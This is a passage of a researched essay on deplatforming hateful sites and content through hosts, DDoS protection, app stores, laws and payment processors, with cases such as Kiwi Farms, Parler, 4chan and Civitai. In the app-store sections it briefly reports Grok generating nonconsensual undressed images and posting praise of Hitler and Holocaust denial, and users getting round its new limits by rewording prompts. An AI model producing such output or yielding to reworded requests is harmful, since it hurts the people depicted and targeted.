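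A site with enemies also needs protection from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers send requests to a server until it can't answer real visitors. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that a teenager can hire such an attack for as little as $10. A protection company such as Cloudflare receives the site's traffic first, discards suspicious requests and passes on the rest. It also hides the server's real address, which makes it hard for attackers to find the server and for people with complaints to find the hosting company.

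An ordinary site buys its hosting and network services from at most three to five companies, often as a package. Fong-Jones (2023) explained in *Reverse engineering hate*, a talk for the campaign End Kiwi Farms, that a site that expects complaints buys each service separately, sometimes through shell companies. Such a site may depend on dozens of providers, but it can keep running if it loses any one of them.

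### Kiwi Farms loses its providers

Members of Kiwi Farms, a forum founded in 2013, collect personal information about people they dislike and harass them online and in person. Many of their targets are transgender, disabled or autistic. By the end of 2022 the forum held 10.1 million posts by 59,160 people. It had already lost card payments, its forum software licence and a registrar, DreamHost, which gave it 14 days to find another. Vu and colleagues found that none of these losses reduced its overall activity.

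In August 2022 a forum member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more, and armed officers came to her home. On 22 August she started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare and other companies drop the forum, and they did so one after another.

| Date in 2022 | Who acted | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Unknown attackers (DDoS) | Posts fell about 35% and recovered the next day |
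| 27–28 August | Internet providers that discarded its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Posts fell about 20%; the forum stayed up at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian rival of Cloudflare | The Russian address went down |
| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection company | Completely offline 19–26 September |
| 23 October | Zayo, a Tier-1 network, and others | Completely offline 23–29 October |

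In response to each loss, the forum's owner found a workaround. He changed protection companies twice, then built his own defence from open-source software. He also changed hosts, set up his own hosting company and sent the traffic through other networks. Members followed him from address to address, and some of their conversation moved to Telegram while the forum was down. Few seem to have moved to the main rival forum, where activity barely changed. The publicity also brought in curious strangers, and worldwide searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold when Cloudflare withdrew.

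Vu and colleagues compared activity before 3 September with activity from then to the end of the year, and found that daily posts, threads, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. About 87% of casual users had left, but 49% of core members were still posting. They also counted 1,488 newcomers, whose posts scored two to two and a half times as toxic as usual on an automated measure for about two weeks.

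The 87% figure overstates the campaign's effect on casual users. The core was the 5,159 people who had written 80% of all posts since 2013, and the casual users were the other 52,430 people who had ever posted. Someone who wrote two posts in 2015 and then lost interest therefore counts as a casual user who left. The core figure has the same problem, so the share of committed members who stayed was probably higher than half. The halving of daily posts and visits is more reliable because it compares the forum shortly before and shortly after the campaign.

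Nobody measured whether harassment fell, which is what matters most to the victims. Vu and colleagues had no police reports or complaints to work from.

### The campaigners' reply

Fong-Jones objected that four months was too short to judge a process that takes months or years. Vu and colleagues had inferred from the number of tweets that the campaigners got bored after a few weeks, but much of the work was private. Fong-Jones also suspected that some "new" members were old ones who had lost their passwords. The researchers had matched unusual usernames and found 83 returning members among 1,571 new accounts, but this method misses anyone who chose an entirely new name.

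Tweeting at companies soon stopped working, so the campaigners complained to the forum's direct host, waited a week, and then wrote to the host's own supplier with evidence of the refusal. Each step up the chain took longer because bigger companies were busier or more indifferent. As a last resort, the campaigners sued. Fong-Jones called the process "broken". After 16 months, 12 volunteers had persuaded 42 providers to drop the forum. This took thousands of hours and about £100,000 in litigation costs, or roughly £2,400 per provider, not counting free legal help.

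Later events support both sides to some extent. Vu and colleagues report that the forum recovered after their study period and at some point matched its old level of activity. Between May and July 2023 it moved mainly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software, and when it tried to return to the ordinary web that July, it was unstable. Continued pressure therefore made the forum much harder to visit, at least for a time, but did not close it. Its operator, Lolcow LLC, was still running it and fighting a lawsuit in September 2026, according to Curcio (2026) in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. Its current traffic is unclear.

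### Following the users instead of the site

A forum's own traffic can't show whether its users have found the same material elsewhere. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using records of 112,705 Americans' online activity from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it record what they do online.

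Parler, a social network popular with the far right, had about 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, and app stores had also removed it. It came back with another host on 25 February. The researchers compared 344 people who had used Parler in December with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites instead, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram.

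The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Parler user's chance of visiting another fringe site on a given day rose from 20% to 35%, while the comparison group's chance rose from 30% to 34%. That month's news presumably caused a 4-point rise in both groups, so losing Parler caused the remaining 11 points. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount if Parler had stayed online, and their checks on earlier weeks suggested that this was true.

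| | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the daily chance of visiting Parler | −17.6 points | −7.4 points |
| Change in the daily chance of visiting another fringe site | +15.9 points | +10.9 points |

Removing Parler had a small and statistically insignificant net effect on visits to fringe sites, Parler included. A sample of 344 may be too small to detect a modest fall, and the study recorded visits, not what people read. Still, it found no evidence that removing Parler reduced exposure to this kind of material.

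Squire is more optimistic in *Bad Gateway*, a 2023 report for the ADL. Squire tracked four American extremist operations using two daily rankings of the million most popular websites. All four stayed online after losing services, but most became less popular.

The neo-Nazi blog the Daily Stormer lost its domain name after it mocked victims of the violence at the 2017 white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville. Two more registrars refused it within two days, and Cloudflare dropped it. The blog has since changed domains at least 16 times. By late November 2017 it ranked at a quarter of its former level or lower, and in 2020 it often failed to make the top million websites.

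The message board 8chan lost its domain in 2015 for hosting child abuse images, but its owner persuaded the registrar to redirect visitors to the new address, and the site regained its ranking in less than a month. In August 2019, after the third mass killer that year had posted a manifesto there, it lost its domain and its protection against cyberattacks, and this time the registrar did not redirect visitors. It reopened in November under another name and has never regained its old ranking.

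Squire's other two cases involve losing access to platforms, not web hosting. TheDonald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, lost its place on Reddit, and the white nationalist Nicholas Fuentes lost access to YouTube and then to a smaller video-streaming site. Fuentes paid a developer to build him a streaming service, where his nightly show drew thousands of viewers instead of tens of thousands.

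Facebook's removals of hate groups are even less like cutting off a web host, but they are useful because the data are so detailed. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with those members' posts. On average, these people saw nearly half a hateful post less per day, a fall of about a tenth from 4.9. Part of the fall was in hateful posts by people who had not been removed.

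The people who had seen least of the organisation began viewing and posting less hate. Those who had seen most of it viewed and posted more at first, but within two months they too were below their starting point. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Meta, could observe only Facebook. They argue that people would have kept posting hate there if the organisations had still been reaching them elsewhere. That is plausible, but someone might also post more carefully on Facebook and say the rest on Telegram.

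### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because of what each study measured. Parler's removal was an almost complete success if only Parler's own traffic is counted. Thomas and Wahedi would not have detected anyone who moved to Gab, and Squire's rankings of the Daily Stormer don't show whether its readers had found another neo-Nazi site. In the earlier formula, the share that returned was about half for Kiwi Farms over four months and nearly all for Parler once the other sites were included.

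Casual members of Kiwi Farms and the outer audience on Facebook drifted away, while committed members looked for a way back. Zhong and Zhang, in *Subdued but Unbroken*, found much the same after Twitter removed the accounts of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in August 2018. Their analysis of 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters showed that the supporters were nearly as cohesive as before. The same pattern appears on Gettr, a more permissive network, where people banned from Twitter were more likely to stay than people who used both networks, according to *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* by Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023).

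Commitment doesn't explain why Parler's users moved to other sites, though, because the study counted anyone who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December. They could turn to several similar networks that were open, free and in the news, and that stayed up when a single company took Parler offline. Kiwi Farms was more distinctive because its members came for its archive of gossip about their targets, which no other forum had.

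Squire concludes that several companies acting at once do more damage to a site than one acting alone, and the timing of events at Kiwi Farms is consistent with this. Its providers withdrew over several weeks, and the owner usually had a replacement ready. The forum went silent for a full week only when it had no working address left.

Squire also concludes that companies should give little advance notice. Reddit restricted TheDonald for months before banning it in June 2020, and by then its members had a replacement site that ranked among the 10,000 most popular. Kiwi Farms likewise used its two weeks' notice from DreamHost to change registrars without interruption. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few sites with different histories. 8chan, for example, also drew readers who were following the QAnon conspiracy theory. TheDonald's replacement had only about a fifth as many users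 as the Reddit forum, so a community may lose most of its audience even with ample warning. Acting without notice is also less fair, because the customer can't correct a mistake or rescue innocent users' data.

### A server that can move in a day

A small fediverse server needs little more than one rented machine and one domain name. Unless it has made enemies, it can do without a company to protect it from attacks, the kind of service whose loss hurt Kiwi Farms most. If the host cancels the contract, an operator with a recent backup can restore everything on another machine the same day. For a couple of days in September 2022, much of Kiwi Farms' traffic went to its own server running Pleroma, a program that connects to the fediverse.

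Losing its domain name disrupts a fediverse server more than losing its web host. An account's address includes the server's name, as an email address does, and other servers recognise the account by it. If the operator changes hosts but keeps the name, followers on other servers notice only an interruption. If the registrar cancels the name, the operator has to start again under a new one. Mastodon has a tool that transfers followers to a new account, but the old account has to start the transfer, and it can't do that once its server's name has stopped working.

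Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts from a hateful server get 10,000 views a month from people on other servers. If the server loses its host for a day, it loses about 330 of those views. If it loses its domain name without warning and only half of its followers find the new accounts, it might lose 5,000. But a new name costs a few dollars and isn't on any blocklist, so moderators elsewhere have to identify the server again.

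Cutting off a server's web hosting or network services does not delete the copies of its posts that other servers already hold. Most people who would bother to run such a server would also return after losing service. VOX-Pol's *Deplatforming*, an online bibliography, includes a study of The Base, a far-right group whose members discussed their bans in encrypted chatrooms on Wire and on Matrix, a messaging network on which anyone can run a server. The study describes the group as having adapted to its bans.

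Views may also be the wrong measure. *Big Trouble on Small Forums* (2026), by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, argues that small and little-known forums are key drivers of extremist violence. A raiding group with 50 members needs a server for only a few hours to plan an attack on another community, and halving its audience would make no difference to the people it attacks.

Cancelling a hosting contract therefore makes most sense against a server that is dedicated to hate and has a mostly casual audience. Few fediverse servers are likely to fit that description. If one member of a birdwatching server posts a hateful picture, the host can remove it only by taking the whole server offline. The host would do better to pass the complaint to the server's moderators, who can delete the picture.

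### Should infrastructure companies judge speech?

On 31 August 2022, Cloudflare said it would protect even immoral sites from attack as long as they broke no US law, according to Vu and colleagues. It argued that dropping a customer over its content would set a bad precedent for a company that handles so much of the internet's traffic, and it preferred to act on court orders rather than public opinion. On 3 September it dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an "unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". It had contacted police in several countries but found them too slow, and it still maintained that a legal process would have been the right policy.

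Cloudflare's management also argued that dropping the forum would only slow the hate down, which was roughly right about the core members but underestimated the effect on the audience. DDoS-Guard and DiamWall also said that judging content was not their job, then dropped the forum. Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for dark-web addresses, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates and gave it three days to find another issuer. It then postponed the decision, partly because only one other organisation issues such certificates.

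The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected in 2023 when the network company Hurricane Electric acted against Kiwi Farms. The EFF did not defend the forum, but argued that companies that carry traffic are poorly placed to judge speech. It also argued that once one of them agrees to block a hated site, governments and pressure groups will demand the same against others, including the minorities that such sites attack. It wanted the police and courts to deal with the crimes. There is evidence for part of this concern. Vu and colleagues note that when Cloudflare cut off Kiwi Farms, it accidentally cut off an unrelated neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same hosting company. The same accident could have affected any other customer of that company.

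Victims can be harmed while they wait for the courts to act. Fong-Jones describes hundreds of threads about individuals, with home addresses, identity numbers and relatives' names, and threats and lies sent to employers and landlords. Three victims, all transgender or non-binary, are known to have killed themselves. The forum's members avoid leaving proof by coordinating elsewhere, hiding sensitive details behind a login and phrasing threats as coded jokes. People who complain to a host may have their complaints published. Fong-Jones compares such sites to those that spread malware, which hosts routinely shut down without a court order.

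Squire adds that a site owner who is busy finding new providers has less time to organise harassment. The ADL called on companies including Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Google to do more.

Vu and colleagues think that the harm may justify action, but that shutting down a whole community requires a law defining illegal content and a neutral judge to apply it. They admit that a regulator who needed a new order for every provider would take months to do what the companies did in hours.

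The comparison with malware works for a site devoted to publishing people's addresses and driving them from their jobs, but much less well for most synthetic hate. A host's staff can recognise a stolen identity number, whereas they would have to interpret the squirrel video. If they misjudged it, they would take down satire along with everything else on the server. The case for cutting off service is strongest when someone is in danger and the site's operators refuse to help.

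### What European and British law asks of a host

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It requires both companies that rent out servers and services that store users' posts, such as a Mastodon server, to accept reports of illegal content. Either can become liable if it learns of such content and doesn't act quickly. Both must also explain to users why their posts were removed, publish their moderation rules, and notify the police if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life.

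The DSA's preamble says that complaints should normally go to whoever can remove the specific item, to avoid harming lawful material. In practice, this means complaining to the server's moderators before the web host, and to the web host before the network. This partly answers the EFF's concern, but does not settle what should happen when the moderators are the problem.

The DSA exempts businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover from further duties, such as running an internal appeals system, but they still have to handle reports. A volunteer's server may fall outside the DSA entirely, because the law covers services "normally provided for remuneration" and it is unsettled whether a server that runs on donations qualifies.

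National regulators supervise small services, while the European Commission concentrates on the largest platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, none of which concerned hateful posts. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly dealt with the risks of adding Grok. The regulator in the country where the operator is based would be responsible for a small server full of hate, but no regulator would deal with it if the operator were outside the EU and ignored the law.

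Britain's Online Safety Act has no exemption for small or volunteer-run services. Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms sue the UK over its age verification law* quotes Ofcom, the regulator, as saying that the Act probably covers more than 100,000 online services, "from the largest social media platforms to the smallest community forum". A service with enough links to Britain must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including material that stirs up racial or religious hatred. It must remove such content quickly after learning of it, and explain in its terms of service how it protects users. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, according to PPC Land's *US websites sue UK regulator over Online Safety Act enforcement*.

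These duties took effect in March 2025, and 4chan soon became the test of whether Ofcom could enforce them abroad. Ofcom asked 4chan for its risk assessment and revenue, got no answer, and fined it £20,000 that October. A daily penalty of £100, capped at 60 days, added £6,000, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000. Of this, £450,000 was for failing to check the ages of visitors to pornography and the rest was for a missing risk assessment and missing terms of service, and none of these fines was for leaving a hateful post online.

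The companies behind 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that it was violating their right to free speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from such suits. Curcio quotes the judge as saying that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The judge did not rule on the free-speech question.

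Ofcom won the ruling but may be unable to collect the money. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, a triumphant post by the forums' lawyer, quotes the judge's observation that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. 4chan says it has no staff or equipment outside the United States, so Ofcom would need an American court to collect. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it would at some point have to accept "that we won't be able to recover that money".

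Companies had by then paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report by the political blog Guido Fawkes that four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors and three were carrying on unchanged. Blocking British visitors reduces exposure in Britain but has no effect on the supply of hateful material. Casual readers will mostly give up, while determined ones will use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country.

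The same law works differently on a volunteer in Leeds who runs a Mastodon server for a few hundred people. Ofcom can find her, fine her and collect the money, so she has a strong reason to write the risk assessment and delete what the law requires. The operator of a hateful server in Texas has no such reason, but British authorities can ask a court to order British internet providers to block his site. Byrne expects Ofcom to ask Parliament for the power to block foreign sites before an investigation instead of after it. Even then, each order would name a particular server, and its operator could open another under a new name the next day.

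## What can app stores control?

The operator of a hateful server can reopen it under a new name the next day but has much less choice about how it reaches people's phones. Nearly every smartphone runs either Apple's iOS or Google's Android. In most countries, iPhone users can install ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store, where staff review each one before release. Android users can install apps from anywhere, though outside China most rely on Google Play. Google also screens what developers submit, partly with language models that flag possible sexual content or hate speech for human review (9to5Google, 2024).

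App stores are closer to a chokepoint than web hosts or model-sharing sites. A spammer who lost a registrar or a web host could easily find another, but a developer whom Apple rejects can't reach iPhone users by turning to Android. However, the stores approve the app, and the posts it displays may be stored on machines that neither the store nor the developer controls.

### Rules that stop at the app

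Apple's *App Review Guidelines* prohibit "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", including commentary about religion, race, sexual orientation or gender. Apps that show users' posts must also filter objectionable material, respond to reports, let people block abusive users and publish contact details. Google bars apps that incite hatred or promote violence against protected groups.

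Meta runs both the Instagram app and the service behind it, so a demand from Apple can affect every post. A Mastodon app works more like a web browser. Its developer doesn't run the thousands of servers it can connect to and can't delete posts on them. The developer can only make the app refuse to open certain servers, as some did after Gab, a far-right network that neither Apple's nor Google's store would carry, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019.

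In January 2021, Google removed Element, an app for the Matrix messaging network, over abusive material on the network's largest server. Google restored the app within about a day, after Element's staff explained that they had already dealt with the material. They could do so because they ran that server, but they could not have deleted the material if someone else had run it.

### Parler and Grok

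Google removed Parler on 8 January 2021, three days before Amazon stopped hosting it. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to improve its moderation, judged its answer inadequate and removed the app on 9 January. Because the three actions came within a few days, the study of Parler's users can't separate the effect of losing the app stores from the effect of losing its host.

After Parler came back online that February, Apple turned down a revised app because its reviewers had found slurs and Nazi symbols with simple searches. The app returned to the App Store on 17 May, with software that labelled hateful posts. The iPhone app hid those posts, while people using the website or the Android version could click through a warning to read them. Google didn't let Parler back into its store until September 2022, but Android owners could install it from Parler's own site in the meantime.

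Apple's demand was met, which reduced exposure to hateful posts on iPhones. The posts stayed on the network, and the demand had no direct effect on their supply.

Apple got more from xAI, the company behind Grok. In January 2026, while X users were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X dealt with the problem, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off* (2026). Neither store removed the apps, but 9to5Mac reports that Apple had contacted both apps' developers after seeing complaints and news coverage, and had demanded a plan for better moderation.

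The rest became public later, when NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent the senators on 30 January. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* recounts that Apple found both apps in breach of its ban on offensive and upsetting content. Apple rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app, before approving a later version.

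During those weeks xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. These measures changed what Grok would produce, not only what iPhone owners could see. Apple was not solely responsible for them, since regulators in several countries were also pressing xAI. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the limits by rewording their requests. Both stores still offered Grok in December 2026, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an article by a campaigner who wants state attorneys general to take action against the stores.

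Parler and xAI both gave in to pressure because they wanted to be on iPhones, and each was a single company that could change its own product. The threat of removal probably had more effect than removal would have had.

### What happens when many apps read the same network

Damus, an iPhone app for the relay-based network Nostr, let readers send small Bitcoin tips to the author of a post. In June 2023 Apple threatened to remove it from the App Store because Apple treats a tip attached to a post as a purchase of digital content, which has to go through Apple's payment system. The developer took the tip button off posts but left it on profiles, and Damus stayed in the store.

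People could still tip individual posts in other Nostr apps and on websites. The relays carried the same posts as before, and their operators didn't have to negotiate with Apple. The dispute was about money, so it is only indirect evidence of what Apple could do about hate, but a demand to hide hateful posts would also have applied to only one app among many.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people view posts from a group of hateful Nostr accounts 10,000 times a month, with half of those views in one iPhone app, and Apple removes that app from its store. Existing users keep their copies, so the removal affects only new users, who would have accounted for a fifth of the app's views, or 1,000. If three-quarters of them install another Nostr app instead, total views fall by 250, or 2.5%. The drop would grow as the app aged without updates, unless its existing users also switched to another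 Nostr app.

Bluesky is somewhere in between, because most people still use the company's own app. If Apple pressed the company to hide a picture, most of the network's users would no longer see it, but that leverage shrinks as users move to independent apps.

### Apps that make pictures

An app store can also affect supply, because it decides which image generators people can easily install on their phones. Both companies treat nudity in these apps more strictly and in more detail than hate.

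Apple tightened its App Store rules on 16 October 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Developers must now prevent and remove intimate images made without the subject's consent, including those made with AI, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. A new rule targets "bait-and-switch" apps, which add features after passing review. None of the changes Apple listed mentions hate, though the older ban on discriminatory content still applies.

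Google's rules have a similar imbalance. They explicitly ban sexual deepfakes made without consent. The rule for AI apps requires developers to prevent all "restricted content" and to let users report offensive output inside the app, but its examples are child abuse and deception, not hate. When Google introduced the rule in 2024, it didn't cover apps that only display AI-made content, according to Gizchina's *Google Play Restricts Inappropriate Content in Generative AI Apps*. A Mastodon app that shows AI-generated hate would fall under the ordinary rules on users' posts.

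The law explains part of the difference. Publishing a sexual deepfake of a real person without consent is a federal crime in the United States, and prosecutors and city lawyers have been pursuing the companies involved. Apple removed several "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, after legal action in July 2026 (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). A hateful cartoon is usually lawful in the United States. It is also harder to judge. Apple generally exempts professional satirists and humorists from its rule on discriminatory content, and the maker of the squirrel video could claim to be joking.

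Even for nudity, enforcement works poorly. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, set up four test accounts for a 13-year-old boy and found 135 nudify apps in the two stores. Its *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) puts their downloads at 5.5 billion, which is so high that it must include general-purpose apps that can also undress people. Weeks later, researchers found a network of more than 400 apps and websites disguised as harmless tools. The apps showed a deepfake generator only after installation, according to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026).

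The senators wrote again in November, questioning whether Apple and Google can monitor apps after approving them (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026). Apple disputed their claims (MacDailyNews, *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store*, 2026). By its own count, Apple kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues in the previous year.

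Hateful pictures are harder for reviewers to catch, because an app needs no hidden feature to make them. A reviewer who tries a few innocent prompts sees a normal image app. I know of no count of hateful apps comparable to the Tech Transparency Project's. Grok posted praise of Hitler in July 2025 and Holocaust denial that autumn, and neither store removed the app. Apple's dealings with xAI over the deepfakes were secret for months, so Apple may also have complained privately about the hate.

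Some apps run open-weight models on the phone itself. Draw Things, in Apple's store since 2022, downloads image models and lets users load their own add-ons. Apple's reviewers can inspect the app but not the files users load later. The rule against hidden features doesn't apply because the app advertises model importing. Google's requirement for a report button achieves little when only the person who requested an image sees it.

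Removing an app from the store doesn't disable copies already installed. The Tech Transparency Project found that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had removed them. If an app depends on a hosted generator, its developer can still switch off the server, but nobody can do this for a model stored on the phone.

### Ways round the stores

The simplest way around an app store is the browser. Apple points developers who dislike its rules to "the open Internet" and Safari. An iPhone owner can open a Mastodon server's website, put its icon on the home screen and, since 2023, get notifications from it. The website is less convenient than an app and harder to discover, which matters to casual users but not to a committed extremist.

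People can also install apps from outside the store. Android has always allowed this, after some warnings. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law whose duties have applied to Apple since March 2024, requires Apple to let iPhone users in the EU use other app stores. Apple may take measures that are strictly necessary to protect the device, but the Act gives it no general right to judge what apps contain. Japan has a similar law. By June 2026 Apple's wording referred more generally to "some markets and certain platforms", according to the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026).

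Apple still checks these outside apps, in a process it calls notarisation, but applies only some of its rules to them. The table uses the April 2026 text of the guidelines and includes the October change to the last row.

| Apple's rule | In the App Store | iPhone apps from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminatory content | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| No pornography | Applies | Doesn't apply |
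| Moderate users' posts | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| No hidden features | Applies | Applies |
| No child exploitation | Applies | Applies |

Someone could offer Europeans an iPhone app for antisemitic cartoons through an alternative app store without breaking any rule that Apple enforces there. National laws on incitement would still apply, and the store might refuse the app. Pornography has already been distributed this way. In February 2025, the European store AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornographic videos. Apple had notarised the app but publicly objected to it. Few people use these stores yet, so a hateful app there would mostly reach people who went looking for it.

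Google, by contrast, announced in August 2025 that Android phones with its services would accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity, even when the apps came from a website or another store. The timetable starts with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extends to the rest of the world from 2027. After protests, Google promised a slower process that would still let experienced users install apps from unverified developers.

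Google presents this as a defence against malware and fraud, and it doesn't involve reviewing app content. But Google would know who developed almost every app and could block all of one developer's apps at once. A developer who now publishes a hateful app anonymously would have to identify himself to Google or limit his audience to people willing to go through the extra steps. The developer of an app for protesters would face the same choice, and his government might ask Google for his name.

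### Who else can use the gate?

Governments already use the stores against their critics. In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, which Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, after criticism from Chinese state media. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting guide by supporters of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Damus disappeared from Apple's store in China two days after it launched.

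App stores' rules against hate can also be used to remove apps that a government opposes. In October 2025, after pressure from the US Department of Justice, Apple removed apps that people used to report sightings of immigration agents. In removing one of them, DeICER, Apple cited its ban on discriminatory and mean-spirited content, treating the agents as a targeted group. Opponents of giving the stores a larger role in policing hate can point to this as an abuse of the rule the stores would have to use.

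Private people may also be able to manipulate a store. *Telegram briefly pulled from the App Store over child sexual abuse material* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple removed Telegram on 3 August 2026 after finding child sexual abuse material in a public group, and restored it shortly afterwards. Telegram's chief executive blamed a "takedown extortionist" who he said had manipulated Apple (*Telegram CEO accuses 'takedown extortionist' of manipulating Apple*, MacDailyNews, 2026). If that is right, one person with a few illegal files could threaten any app that displays strangers' posts. A small Mastodon app would find it much harder than Telegram to get Apple's attention and be restored.

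One reply is that app stores have the power to remove apps whether or not they use it against hate. In 2017, China used its licensing rules to make Apple remove hundreds of VPN apps, without needing Parler's removal as a precedent. This reply is persuasive for governments that can order a removal. It is less persuasive for the United States, where officials can't lawfully ban speech like DeICER's and have to rely on a company's own rules, which Apple sums up with a judge's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it".

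People who want stricter app stores can also ask for better procedure. The Digital Services Act already requires the stores to give developers in the EU reasons for a removal and a way to challenge it. Apple could do the same everywhere, publish government requests as they arrive, and give the developer of an open-network app time to block a named server before removing the app. These steps would have spared Element its day offline, but they wouldn't have saved DeICER, whose developer knew the reason for the removal and disagreed with it. A working way to install apps that Apple and Google don't control would protect him, but it would also protect the makers of hateful apps.

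## Does cutting off the money work?

Visa, Mastercard and PayPal are about as hard for a business to replace as the two big app stores, so campaigners against hate groups have often asked them to act. A payment company's effect depends on which money it stops. Supporters donate to hate groups and buy their merchandise. Some people who make AI images pay an AI service or a model-sharing site. Social media companies pay many of the people who post on them, including some who post synthetic hate. Most synthetic hate would continue without donations and AI subscriptions, but some of it is made only because a platform pays for it.

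### Donations, merchandise and cryptocurrency

After the white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville in August 2017, PayPal stopped serving some American hate groups but kept serving others. *Defunding Hate* (Tusikov, 2019, *Surveillance & Society*) uses this uneven record to show the difficulties a payment company faces when it acts as a regulator.

The record is uneven. PayPal's rules forbid transactions "involving the promotion of hate or intolerance", but according to *Investigation*, an article by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, at least nine far-right groups use PayPal to sell goods or take donations. One €12 mug has "Foreign rapists out" printed on it in French, which PayPal's staff could have caught without any subtle interpretation. Former employees blamed the lapses on staff cuts and the company's culture.

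Even a complete cut-off may achieve little. Kiwi Farms stayed as busy as before after losing Mastercard, Visa and PayPal in 2016, because its members came to talk about their targets, which they could do without paying. Running a small site is also cheap. As an invented example, suppose a hateful fediverse server costs $50 a month and 100 supporters each give $5. If the operator loses card payments and nine in ten donors give up, the remaining ten still cover the cost. The spam shops in *Click Trajectories* would have found it harder to survive on a tenth of their sales.

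Merchandise sellers depend on payments more than forums do, but a seller who also believes in what he posts might continue without the income.

Donors who want to keep giving can use cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send each other without a bank or card company. Hate groups took it up early. In August 2017, while the Daily Stormer was losing one domain name after another, someone sent its editor 14.88 bitcoin (1488 is a neo-Nazi code), then worth about $60,000. In December 2020 a donor in France sent bitcoin worth about $522,000 to 22 addresses, most of them belonging to far-right figures. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calculated that nearly half went to Nicholas Fuentes, whom YouTube had banned that February.

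Cryptocurrency, however, is a poor substitute for a shop's card payments. Someone who would buy a €12 mug on impulse is unlikely to open an account with a cryptocurrency exchange first. Bitcoin transactions are also public, which is how Chainalysis could count the French donation. A recipient who wants to pay his rent usually has to change the bitcoin into ordinary money through an exchange, a company that checks identities and can turn him away. Cryptocurrency can therefore work well for a group with a few rich admirers, but probably not for a shop with many casual customers.

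Cutting off donations may make it harder for a hate group to pay for staff, travel and lawyers. Hateful pictures cost almost nothing to make, so the group would probably give those up last.

### What happened when Civitai lost its card processor

The model-sharing site Civitai also generates images on its own computers. Users pay for these through a membership or with Buzz, a currency they buy on the site, so Civitai needs a card processor, a company that handles card payments for merchants.

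The April 2025 rules that Civitai adopted under pressure from payment companies dealt mostly with sexual content. They also banned material that promotes hate or extremist ideologies, but the payment companies were worried about pornography. The new rules didn't satisfy the card processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that users had until that Friday to buy Buzz or a year's membership by card. In an update two days later, it said the processor had "pulled out a day early, without warning".

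404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* explains that Civitai was losing its ability to sell Buzz and new memberships. The site promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and cards again the next month. It also removed models that reproduce the faces and bodies of real people. Users had been making sexual deepfakes with these models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that TensorArt soon announced "temporary" limits on models, tools and posts involving pornography or real celebrities, and also blamed payment processors.

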